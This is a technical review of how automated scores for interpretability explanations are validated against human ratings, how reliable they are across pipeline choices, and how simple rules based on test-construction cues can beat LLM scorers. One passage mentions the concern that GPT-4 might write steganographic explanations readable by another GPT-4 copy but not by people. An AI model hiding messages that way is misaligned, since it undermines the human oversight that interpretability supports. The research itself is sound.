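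Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. When they used only scores from GEMBA, which prompts a language model, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true value only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human ratings alone. PPSR also distinguished metrics better than SPA did. For English–German in 2022, it found significant differences in 412 of 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 306 for SPA. In simulations with few human ratings, the standard significance test could be overconfident, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test in such cases.

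Comparing dictionaries is harder than comparing explainers. Two explainers can describe the same features, so their scores can be paired, with each feature's difficulty affecting both. The features of two dictionaries generally can't be paired, so the comparison must treat the samples as independent. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of losing the pairing on translation data by ignoring which translations came from the same segment. With human ratings alone, the variance of the estimated difference rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. The combined method also works for unpaired samples, but it usually needs more ratings to reach the same precision. A study with enough human ratings to compare two explainers may therefore have too few to compare two dictionaries.

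## How well the scores agree with people

Few studies have compared explanation scores with human judgement, and they gave people different tasks. Some had people rate explanations, one had them judge features without any explanation, and one had them label images and used a formula to calculate a judgement from the labels. The size of the correlation means little unless the reader knows which task people were given.

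### OpenAI's contractors

In the GPT-2 project, Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations of neurons. Because GPT-4 both wrote explanations and read them to predict activations, one worry was that it might have produced wording that was useful to another copy of GPT-4 but uninformative to people. Atkinson and Feucht call this steganography, the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking text. They report that people did prefer the explanations that scored well.

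People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and were also better at predicting activations from an explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better than smaller ones but that none reached human performance.

People's preference for higher-scoring explanations is the right kind of evidence for using the score to choose between explanations of one neuron. But it shows only that the score agrees with people more often than not, which would be true whether they agreed on 55% of pairs or 95%.

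### Ratings of 81 explanations

Paulo and colleagues measured how well the scores agree with human ratings. Their evaluators, whom the paper doesn't describe further, read an explanation beside a passage and chose one of four answers: the explanation was unrelated to the text, vaguely related, incomplete but present in the text, or a description of the tokens' activation. They covered 700 passages and 81 explanations, with at least five passages per explanation. Each explanation's human rating was the average of the answers it received.

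The table gives the Spearman correlation of each automated score with these ratings. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals for *n* = 81, from the usual formula for a rank correlation *r*:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

| Score | Correlation with people | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
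| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

The right way to compare two scores here is with a paired test, not by checking whether their intervals overlap, because all five scores were evaluated on the same 81 features and human ratings. Each interval reflects the chance involved in drawing those features and ratings, which affects all five scores. If the raters were careless with ten of the features, for example, the correlations for fuzzing and simulation would probably both fall. The difference between the two correlations is therefore more certain than either correlation alone, and the more closely the two scores agree with each other, the more certain it is.

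The standard paired test for two correlations that share a variable requires the correlation between the two automated scores. For fuzzing and simulation, this was 0.75 on the larger sample of 800 explanations. The test then gives *p* = 0.12 for the difference between fuzzing and simulation, compared with 0.33 if the two are treated as independent. For fuzzing against detection, the paired *p* is about 0.10. The test clearly separates detection from surprisal (*p* of about 0.003), although their intervals also overlap.

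Fuzzing, simulation and detection probably agree with these raters better than surprisal does, but fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is unproven. If the true correlations were 0.69 and 0.60, a study would need roughly 260 features for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These *p*-values are rough because the test was designed for Pearson correlations and the 81 explanations may not behave like the 800. A permutation test on the original ratings would give more reliable values.

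A more basic limit is that the study has only one explanation per feature. It can therefore test only how scores rank features, not whether the better of two explanations gets the higher score or whether scores are reliable for comparing dictionaries.

The four answers also favour some scores over others. "A description of the tokens' activation" only makes sense for a passage in which the feature fired, so raters couldn't mark an explanation down for also fitting passages in which it didn't. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it fits every active passage, and a rater could fairly give it the top answer each time. Fuzzing also gave this explanation full marks in the example with eight passages. Some of fuzzing's agreement with people may therefore come from both missing the same kind of error.

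### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, which they call intruder detection, uses no explanations. They used dictionaries trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each question had five passages. Four activated the feature and came from the same tenth of its activation range, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Markers surrounded the active tokens in the four passages and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The feature's score was the share of questions the judge got right.

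Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves. In their July 2025 preprint, they judged 56 features, answering 10 to 20 questions on most of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 per feature. The Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.85. In the version published at ICLR 2026, the sample grew to 105 features and the correlation was 0.83, with an approximate interval from 0.76 to 0.88.

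People averaged 64% on the larger sample and 78% on the most strongly activating passages. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. They did better than the model on most features, so a model's average accuracy will understate how many features a person could understand, even when it ranks the features well.

Agreement with people depends heavily on the model that does the scoring. The Pearson correlation with the human judges' accuracy was 0.83 for Claude, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.52 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The stronger models' accuracies correlated with each other at up to 0.90. Part of the gap between model-model and model-human agreement is noise, because the human accuracies are based on far fewer questions. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models share a way of seeing features that people lack.

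Two judges answered three to five questions about each of the 40 features in a smaller set. Their accuracies correlated at 0.87. Claude's correlated with one judge's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69. These correlations are less reliable than they look because each accuracy is based on so few questions. On four questions, a judge whose true accuracy is 64% will often get two right and often get all four, by luck. Two judges who saw different questions would therefore be unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.87. They more likely saw the same questions, in which case the correlation mostly shows that they found the same passages easy.

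A correlation of 0.83 is higher than any in the study of 81 explanations, mainly because people and models do the same task here, as Paulo and Belrose note. The intruder detection result is evidence that the model can judge whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, but not that it can judge an explanation of that pattern. If someone shuffled all the explanations in a dictionary, so that the citrus feature was labelled "legal disclaimers", every explanation would be wrong, but the human accuracies, the model's accuracies and the correlation between them would not change.

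The ICLR version does include scores that use explanations. Across the 105 features, fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with human intruder accuracy, and detection scores had a correlation of 0.48. This difference is well beyond chance in the same paired test, so fuzzing's lead over detection is clear here, though it was uncertain in the earlier study. But fuzzing and the intruder task both show marked tokens, which detection does not, and both place the marks at random in the wrong cases. A judge who is good at noticing that the marks make no sense will therefore do well at both.

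The people in the comparison that produced the 0.77 never saw an explanation, yet their accuracy predicts the explanation's fuzzing score rather well. Across features, then, much of the variation in fuzzing scores seems to reflect how clear the feature is rather than how well someone described it. This result supports using the score to rank features by clarity, but not to pick the better of two descriptions.

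Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which measures whether a feature's active passages lie close together according to an embedding model. In the preprint, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy. For the published version, they switched to a larger embedding model and fine-tuned it on about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The correlation rose to 0.78. Without the fine-tuning, the larger model reached only 0.42. A correlation with human accuracy therefore applies only to a particular model and its training, and a new model needs a new check even if the method stays the same.

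### What good human labels cost

A rater who sees only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can't notice false alarms. Having people label inputs from the whole dataset solves this problem but is expensive. The latest version of *Beyond Top Activations*, from CVPR 2026, calculates the cost for image networks. Its raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw an explanation and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept, without seeing the neuron's activations. The researchers then computed the Pearson correlation between these labels and the activations, so nobody had to judge whether an explanation was good.

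Each task of 15 images cost six cents, or $0.004 per label. With 50,000 images and three raters per image, evaluating one explanation of one neuron costs $600. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that evaluating a few thousand neurons this way would cost about $1 million.

Most of that money would buy labels of images that plainly lack the concept. The first saving comes from importance sampling, which shows raters mainly the images that contribute most to the correlation. Write *ā* for the neuron's activation and *c̄* for the concept label, each shifted to an average of zero and scaled to a standard deviation of one. The correlation is the average of *ā*·*c̄*, and the ideal sampling probability of an image is proportional to the size of that product. Since the labels are unknown in advance, SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies a guess. A fifth of the sampling weight is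 spread evenly over all images so that none is left out. The estimate from a sample of *n* images is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\bar a_j\,\bar c_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of drawing image *j* under uniform sampling and *q*ⱼ the probability actually used. An image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn counts for a hundredth as much. This cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

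The method helps most with concepts that SigLIP could nearly have labelled by itself. When SigLIP could detect a neuron's concept almost perfectly, the average error of an estimate based on 180 images fell from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. When SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was still 27%.

The other problem is careless or mistaken labelling. The researchers estimated that a rater gives the wrong answer 23% of the time. For a rare concept, errors at that rate could push the correlation close to zero. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, and three raters per image make independent errors at that rate. The majority would correctly mark about 43 of the 50, and wrongly mark about 6,700 of the others. A perfect explanation of a perfect on-off neuron would then have a correlation of only 0.07. Real mistakes are less evenly spread than this, because people rarely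 confuse things that look very different, but even much lower error rates would noticeably reduce the correlation.

Instead of counting votes, the researchers use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is present. Let η be the error rate, β the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone has looked, and *k* the number of raters out of *m* who say yes. Then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

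With η = 0.23 and the default β = 0.05, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 0.66 that the concept is present. Two out of three give only 0.15, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Pooling the ratings this way cuts the number needed per image to about a third.

Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron–explanation pairs by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. Each pair uses 180 images and three raters, and costs $2.16.

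These figures replace more optimistic ones from the first version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a 150-fold saving, from $108,000 to $720. That estimate came from validating the method on five neurons with unambiguous concepts, where the rater error rate was 13%. The later test used ten neurons and twice as many images for each.

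### When the model helps the raters

The labels become more accurate when the researchers replace the constant β in the Bayesian formula with SigLIP's estimate for each image. On the ten neurons with known labels, the expected error at $2.16 per pair was about 25% with the constant and 20% with SigLIP's estimate.

SigLIP alone did nearly as well, with an error about 15% higher than the combined method's. This made it about as accurate as roughly 800 human labels per explanation. Human labels alone became the best option only above about 1,000 labels. So at the study's actual budget of 540 labels, human judgement was noisier than the automated score it might be used to check. This holds for ImageNet concepts, which a model like SigLIP recognizes well, but may not hold for subtler ones.

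Mixing the two sources creates a problem for meta-evaluation. The large study compared five methods of explaining neurons, each limited to one concept per neuron. The researchers had also scored the same methods automatically, using labels from SigLIP. These are the average correlations for a layer of ViT-B-16, an image classifier.

| Method | SigLIP alone | People, constant β | People, SigLIP's estimate as β |
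|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

The automated score and the people agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of methods. All three disagreements are among the bottom three methods, whose human averages have standard errors of about 0.013 and are too close to rank reliably. Adding SigLIP's estimate to the human labels raises the agreement to all ten pairs, but this doesn't show perfect agreement with people, because the automated score is then partly compared with itself.

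The same contamination affects Linear Explanations, which came first in every column, because the version tested here also learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect could easily be due to chance with the constant β (*p* = 0.43) but is significant with SigLIP's estimate (*p* = 0.004). On ResNet-50, the two *p*-values are 0.06 and 0.002. The researchers describe the order of the methods as quite consistent across ways of pooling the ratings, which is fair for the top two places on ViT-B-16 but less so for the lower places.

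These results modestly support using an automated score to compare explainers. The score gave the same top two explainers as people did on both networks. On ResNet-50, it matched people's ordering of nine of the ten pairs with the constant β.

### Whether human judgement deserves to be the standard

Human raters don't always agree with each other. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the large image study, kappa was 0.27 for explanations of ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, even though the raters each had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. On the ten neurons of the validation test, kappa was 0.40 for the hired raters and 0.77 for three of the authors. High agreement between authors, as in the intruder study, is therefore a poor predictor of agreement among hired raters in a larger study.

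Part of the disagreement came from the explanations. MAIA sometimes described a neuron as "Undetermined Selectivity", and even a careful rater cannot tell which pictures fit that description.

The inputs shown to raters matter as much as the choice of raters. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that raters who see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also miss its weaker activations. An example from Paulo and colleagues shows how this could reverse a rater's verdict. One feature fires on buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, but also on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. An explainer that saw only the passages with the strongest activations described the buffers and left out the rest. A rater who saw the same passages would have had no reason to object. On passages from the whole activation range, this explanation scored 0.74 on detection, while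 one that included Buffy scored 0.93.

Methods built around the inputs that activate a feature most strongly did worse when raters labelled a wider set of inputs. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which both use large language models, did no better than simpler methods in the crowdsourced study. The researchers attribute this to explanations that were too specific and uneven in quality. However, Atkinson and Feucht recount an earlier test on artificial neurons with known labels, in which human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

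An explanation can also be convincing but false. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Even the explanations that GPT-4's own scoring rated best had a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. A person who reads such an explanation next to a few well-chosen passages can't tell that its precision or recall is low.

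People are much better at judging whether a text or picture fits a description, and raters in the crowdsourced image study only had to do this. The rest of the score came from the measured activations. But hired raters are rarely experts, and the researchers warn that their method may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. Language models have many features that require such knowledge. For example, a rater would need to recognise errors in program code to label passages for the feature that fires on them.

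## Whether a score repeats when the pipeline changes

Each correlation with people's judgments comes from one run of a scoring pipeline. A run with different passages or a different explainer would have given the same features different scores, and a score that changes a lot between runs can't agree closely with any other measure. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each choice affects the scores by varying one at a time.

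The study used features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 active features per condition. It computed four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity), using Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout.

| Choice | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Text corpus | the Pile (mixed text, on which the dictionaries were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
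| Random draw | five draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | the original explanation and three paraphrases |

For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures (standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), which differ in how they keep most features at zero and how they organise the dictionary.

### How to measure stability

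The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{features}}+\sigma^2_{\text{conditions}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The second term in the denominator covers shifts that affect all features' scores together, such as higher scores on one corpus than another. The third covers changes that differ from feature to feature. An ICC of 1 means each feature's score stays the same every time. Sample estimates can fall below 0 when scores for the same feature vary more than expected from the differences between features.

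The ICC has several versions, which can give very different values for the same scores. Suppose three features score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on one draw of passages and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the next. The "consistency" version leaves out the shared drop of 0.2 and gives 1. The "absolute agreement" version includes the shift as unwanted variance and gives 0.33. The one-way version has no separate term for a shift, so the shift counts as random error and the result is 0. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call the one-way version invalid and misleading when such shifts are present, and recommend reporting the other two. Van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way version for random draws and absolute agreement for the other choices.

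A variance decomposition compares how much scores vary with each pipeline choice. It models each score as an overall average plus separate random contributions from the feature, the corpus, the draw and so on, then estimates the variance of each contribution.

The third measure, top-*k* overlap, compares the features that a researcher would pick out under two conditions. It takes the *k* best-scoring features under each condition and divides the number in both lists by the number in either, which gives the Jaccard index. Two random lists of *k* features from *N* would have an index of about *k*/(2*N* − *k*). The lift is the observed index divided by this value, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no better than chance.

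### Where the variation comes from

The table gives each source's share of the variance, in per cent.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
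| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100 without the differences between features, so these are shares of the variance from the five sources, not of all the variance in the scores. They also depend on which versions one compares. For example, program code is a deliberately extreme choice of corpus, and leaving it out would probably reduce the corpus share. Van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate because they didn't test every combination of choices. Still, architecture contributes at most 2% on Pythia, and only a very different set of pipeline choices would make its share large.

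The 15% for detection on Apertus is somewhat doubtful. In the architecture comparison, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. But in the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.62, with nominally the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The gap between its two runs was as large as the gap between architectures. The cause may be a difference in how the two experiments handled features with fewer than ten activating passages, which made up about half of the active features on Apertus.

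Noise can also hide real differences between architectures. Researchers often express a difference between two averages in standard deviations, as Cohen's *d*. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that measurement error leaves the expected difference unchanged but widens the spread, so that

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.25, a true difference of half a standard deviation shows up as a quarter of a standard deviation. A small observed difference between architectures is therefore weak evidence that they are equally interpretable.

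### Steady averages and changing top tens

Average detection scores on Pythia barely moved between draws, ranging from 0.611 to 0.629, but the features at the top of the list changed. These are the lifts for the ten best-scoring features.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Draw | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Explainer | 12.2 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 20.8 |
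| Wording | 28.2 | 42.9 | 9.3 | 42.9 |

A lift of 42.9 means nine of the ten features stay the same. With 250 features, a lift of 2 means the two lists share less than one feature on average. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for detection across draws runs from 0 to 3.2), but detection clearly doesn't give a dependable top ten when the passages change. Van der Ben and colleagues still find it the most stable score overall. Ties probably contribute, because all the detection scores they print for individual features are multiples of 0.05, and when many features share a score, small changes decide which ones make the list.

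A stable average with unstable individual rankings is a familiar pattern in psychology. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. Nearly everyone shows this effect, and it replicates easily. But the tasks' reliability for ranking individuals averaged only 0.45. This is consistent with the ICC formula, because when people, or features, differ little from each other, even a small measurement error can change their order without changing the average.

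Averages aren't always steady, however. These are the mean simulation scores for the five draws.

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The averages differ between draws by up to 0.65, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. If each feature's passages were drawn independently, chance would move an average over some 240 features by only about 0.02. Something that a draw fixes for all features must therefore be responsible, perhaps the order in which the scorer sees the passages. This common shift lowers the one-way ICC, which was negative for simulation, and it may account for much of the 50% share attributed to draws in simulation. It can't be the whole problem, because a common shift doesn't change how the features rank, and the top tens overlapped no more than chance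 would predict.

Gemini Flash gave one Pythia feature nearly the same explanation on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Scores therefore need to be checked even when the explanations stay similar.

### The limit on agreement

The limit that reliability sets on agreement follows from splitting each measurement into a stable part and random error. Write the explanation score as *X* = *T* + *E* and the reference standard, such as human ratings, as *Y* = *U* + *F*. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of *X* and *Y*, but they do increase the variance of each. It follows that

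$$\text{corr}(X,Y) = \text{corr}(T,U)\,\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}$$

where *r* is the reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.18 can't be expected to correlate above √0.18, or about 0.42, even with a perfect standard. A disappointing correlation may therefore come from a score that measures the right thing badly.

The limit is correct only if it is calculated from the right reliability. When a validation study scores every feature on the same draw, a shift common to all features doesn't change the correlation, so the consistency ICC is the relevant one. In the example with three features, the one-way ICC of 0 would imply that the score can't correlate with anything, although scores from either draw could correlate perfectly with the truth. The limit can also fail if the scorer's errors are related to the human raters' errors, for instance because the same passages mislead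 both. These shared errors can raise the observed correlation above the limit without making the score more accurate.

### When averaging helps

If the error comes from the particular passages drawn, more passages reduce it. For the average of *n* equally good, independent measurements, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

| Measurements averaged | Reliability | Limit with a perfect standard |
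|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Features are commonly scored on few passages, so their scores can vary considerably by chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) follows SAEBench in scoring each feature on 14 passages. If the scorer's true accuracy on a feature is 80%, the standard error of its score is about 11 percentage points, so the scores can't reliably rank features that differ by only a few points.

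Asking the same scorer about the same passages again helps much less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of each item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If repeated ratings have correlation ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand repeats are equivalent to fewer than two independent ratings.

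Using more passages from one corpus gives a more precise estimate of the feature's score on that corpus, but it doesn't remove differences between corpora. This matters most for detection on Pythia, where the choice of corpus accounts for three times as much of the variation in scores as the draw of passages. For fuzzing on Apertus, averaging over several wordings of the explanation would help most.

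### A different score or a different feature

Scores may differ between corpora because, as Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge, a feature may really behave differently on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron whose most activating sentences in one dataset were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they were sentences that began with a date and were about historical events. The neurons they studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. If the explanation "questions about song meanings" scored lower on Wikipedia, the lower score would be correct, because the explanation doesn't describe the sentences that most activate the neuron there.

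In the newer study, the explainer generated a separate explanation for each corpus. For one Apertus feature, the explanations were headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. The score repeats fairly well here, but the four explanations can't all be complete.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores mostly differed about as much between similar corpora as between dissimilar ones. They use this result to answer the objection that real changes in a feature's behaviour caused the instability. The Pile and C4 both consist largely of general text, so a feature should behave much the same on each. If the objection were right, scores on these two corpora should nearly match, and scores on program code should differ far more.

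This answer works better for some scores than for others. On Pythia, the average detection score differed by 0.02 between the Pile and C4 and by 0.03 between the Pile and code. The average simulation score differed by 0.03 and 0.14, respectively. So some of the corpus effect on simulation grows with the distance between corpora, as it would if features behaved differently on code. A direct test would score the same explanation repeatedly on each corpus, to separate lasting differences between corpora from random sampling variation.

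### Fuzzing's two reputations

Fuzzing scores were the least repeatable when only the wording changed. On one set of features, their ICC across paraphrases was 0.24, compared with 0.82 for detection and 0.86 for simulation. Yet in the study by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.69. By the formula above, even with perfect raters, that correlation requires a reliability of at least about 0.48 (or 0.30, using the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval).

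Both results can hold because a score's reliability depends on the features being scored and the pipeline used. In van der Ben and colleagues' pipeline, fuzzing averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 under every condition, where guessing gives 0.5. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, scores vary little between features, so the ICC will be low even if the errors are small. Paulo and colleagues reported fuzzing scores above 0.9 for some explanations, and their standard set-up tested each feature on many more passages.

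The two studies also varied different things. In the human study, people and the scorer judged the same explanation in the same words, so it never tested fuzzing on a paraphrase. If a clumsy phrase lowered both the human rating and the fuzzing score, it would have raised the correlation between them. The high agreement therefore supports fuzzing as Paulo and colleagues ran it, for explanations as written, but not a shorter test that hardly separates features.

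### A stability check and a reporting list

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run their pipeline several times, changing only one choice. They suggest varying the random draw by default because it is the easiest to repeat. A score passes if its mean ICC is at least 0.5 and its top-*k* lift is at least 2. They describe passing as a minimum condition for comparing results across papers, and it is a low one. An ICC of 0.5 limits the correlation with a perfect standard to 0.71, and the top tens from two runs can share less than one feature on average and still pass the lift test. Using scores to pick out features requires far more overlap. The check also can't detect cues that are present in every setting of the pipeline and raise scores without the explanation.

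They also ask papers to report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

Machine translation needed a similar remedy. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same translations under several common settings and found differences of up to 1.8 BLEU points, often more than the improvements that papers claimed. The differences came mainly from how researchers split and normalised the reference text, which many papers didn't report. Post released a tool, SacreBLEU, that standardises these steps and prints a short signature recording the settings. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) found that papers still often left the signature out.

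Two papers describe SAEBench's detection score differently. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ten of the 14 test passages are sampled with more weight on strong activations and two are random. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, two are sampled with that weighting and ten are random. If the feature is inactive in all the random passages, a scorer that always answers "active" would get 0.86 on the first mix and 0.29 on the second. A reader comparing the two papers' scores can't tell whether the papers used different mixes or one description contains a mistake.

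The proposed list omits the scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and name it as a source of instability they didn't study. The list should include it because agreement with people in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test depended heavily on which model answered the questions.

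## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

Scores can be stable even if a scorer could pass the test without the explanation. Researchers in other fields have found such tests by withholding the part of the input that the task is supposed to require and measuring how well a model does with the rest.

### Hypothesis-only baselines and sentinel metrics

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained only on hypotheses got 67% of the answers right on SNLI, a large, popular dataset. Always giving the most common answer would have got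 34%. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in the wording. They often used words like "nobody" or "no" to contradict a premise. When they had to write something that might be true, they often added a purpose, as the example in their instructions did. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that a hypothesis-only model did better than always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets, and recommends reporting this baseline with every new dataset.

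Sentinel metrics apply the same idea to translation. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained three metrics on human ratings, giving one only the source, one only the reference and one only the translation. The source-only and reference-only sentinels, which were the two control metrics in the WMT 2024 data, can't distinguish a good translation of a sentence from a bad one, so a sound ranking should put them last. On Chinese–English translations from 2023, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation, above GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4. When Perrella and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each source segment, the sentinel fell to last and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to first.

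The translation-only sentinel is a less clear case because it can measure fluency, which is part of translation quality. In the 2024 data that Dilanni and Deutsch analysed, it ranked sixth of 26 metrics by accuracy with tie calibration and 16th by their own statistic, PDP.

### Three cues in the test items

For feature explanations, the corresponding baseline is a rule that has no access to the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen also withholds the text of the passages. Chen's rules can use only how the test was built: each token's position, whether it is marked, and which passage it belongs to.

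In fuzzing, one cue is the number of marked tokens. Chen studied results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their explanations and scores. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation reaches 30% of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as the activating passages have active tokens on average, rounded up. Non-activating passages tend to have more marks because that average includes weakly active tokens, which fall below the 30% threshold and get no mark in the activating passages.

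If a feature fires strongly on "stop" and faintly on the next word, an activating passage has one mark and a silent passage has two. Chen found a real run with exactly these numbers, in which counting marks gives all 25 correct answers. On average, silent passages had 3.6 marks and activating passages had 1.9.

The table gives balanced accuracies for three rules and for the language models that produced the stored scores, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

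| Scorer or rule | 500 GPT-2 features | 500 held-out GPT-2 features | 12 Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, with the explanation | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| "Yes" unless the passage has *n* marks | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

The 0.969 somewhat overstates how well the rule does, because the rule has to be given *n*, which no scorer gets. The last two rules need only the marks. Chen thought of them after seeing the data but fixed their definitions before testing them on the held-out features, where they still beat the language models. On Gemma, with only 27 runs, neither of these two rules differs from the language models by more than chance could explain.

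Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. Running one version of that code on all 2,030 stored runs gave the same marks and reproduced each run's stored order of passages, which depends on *n*. This is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right, although Chen couldn't confirm which version the website had used.

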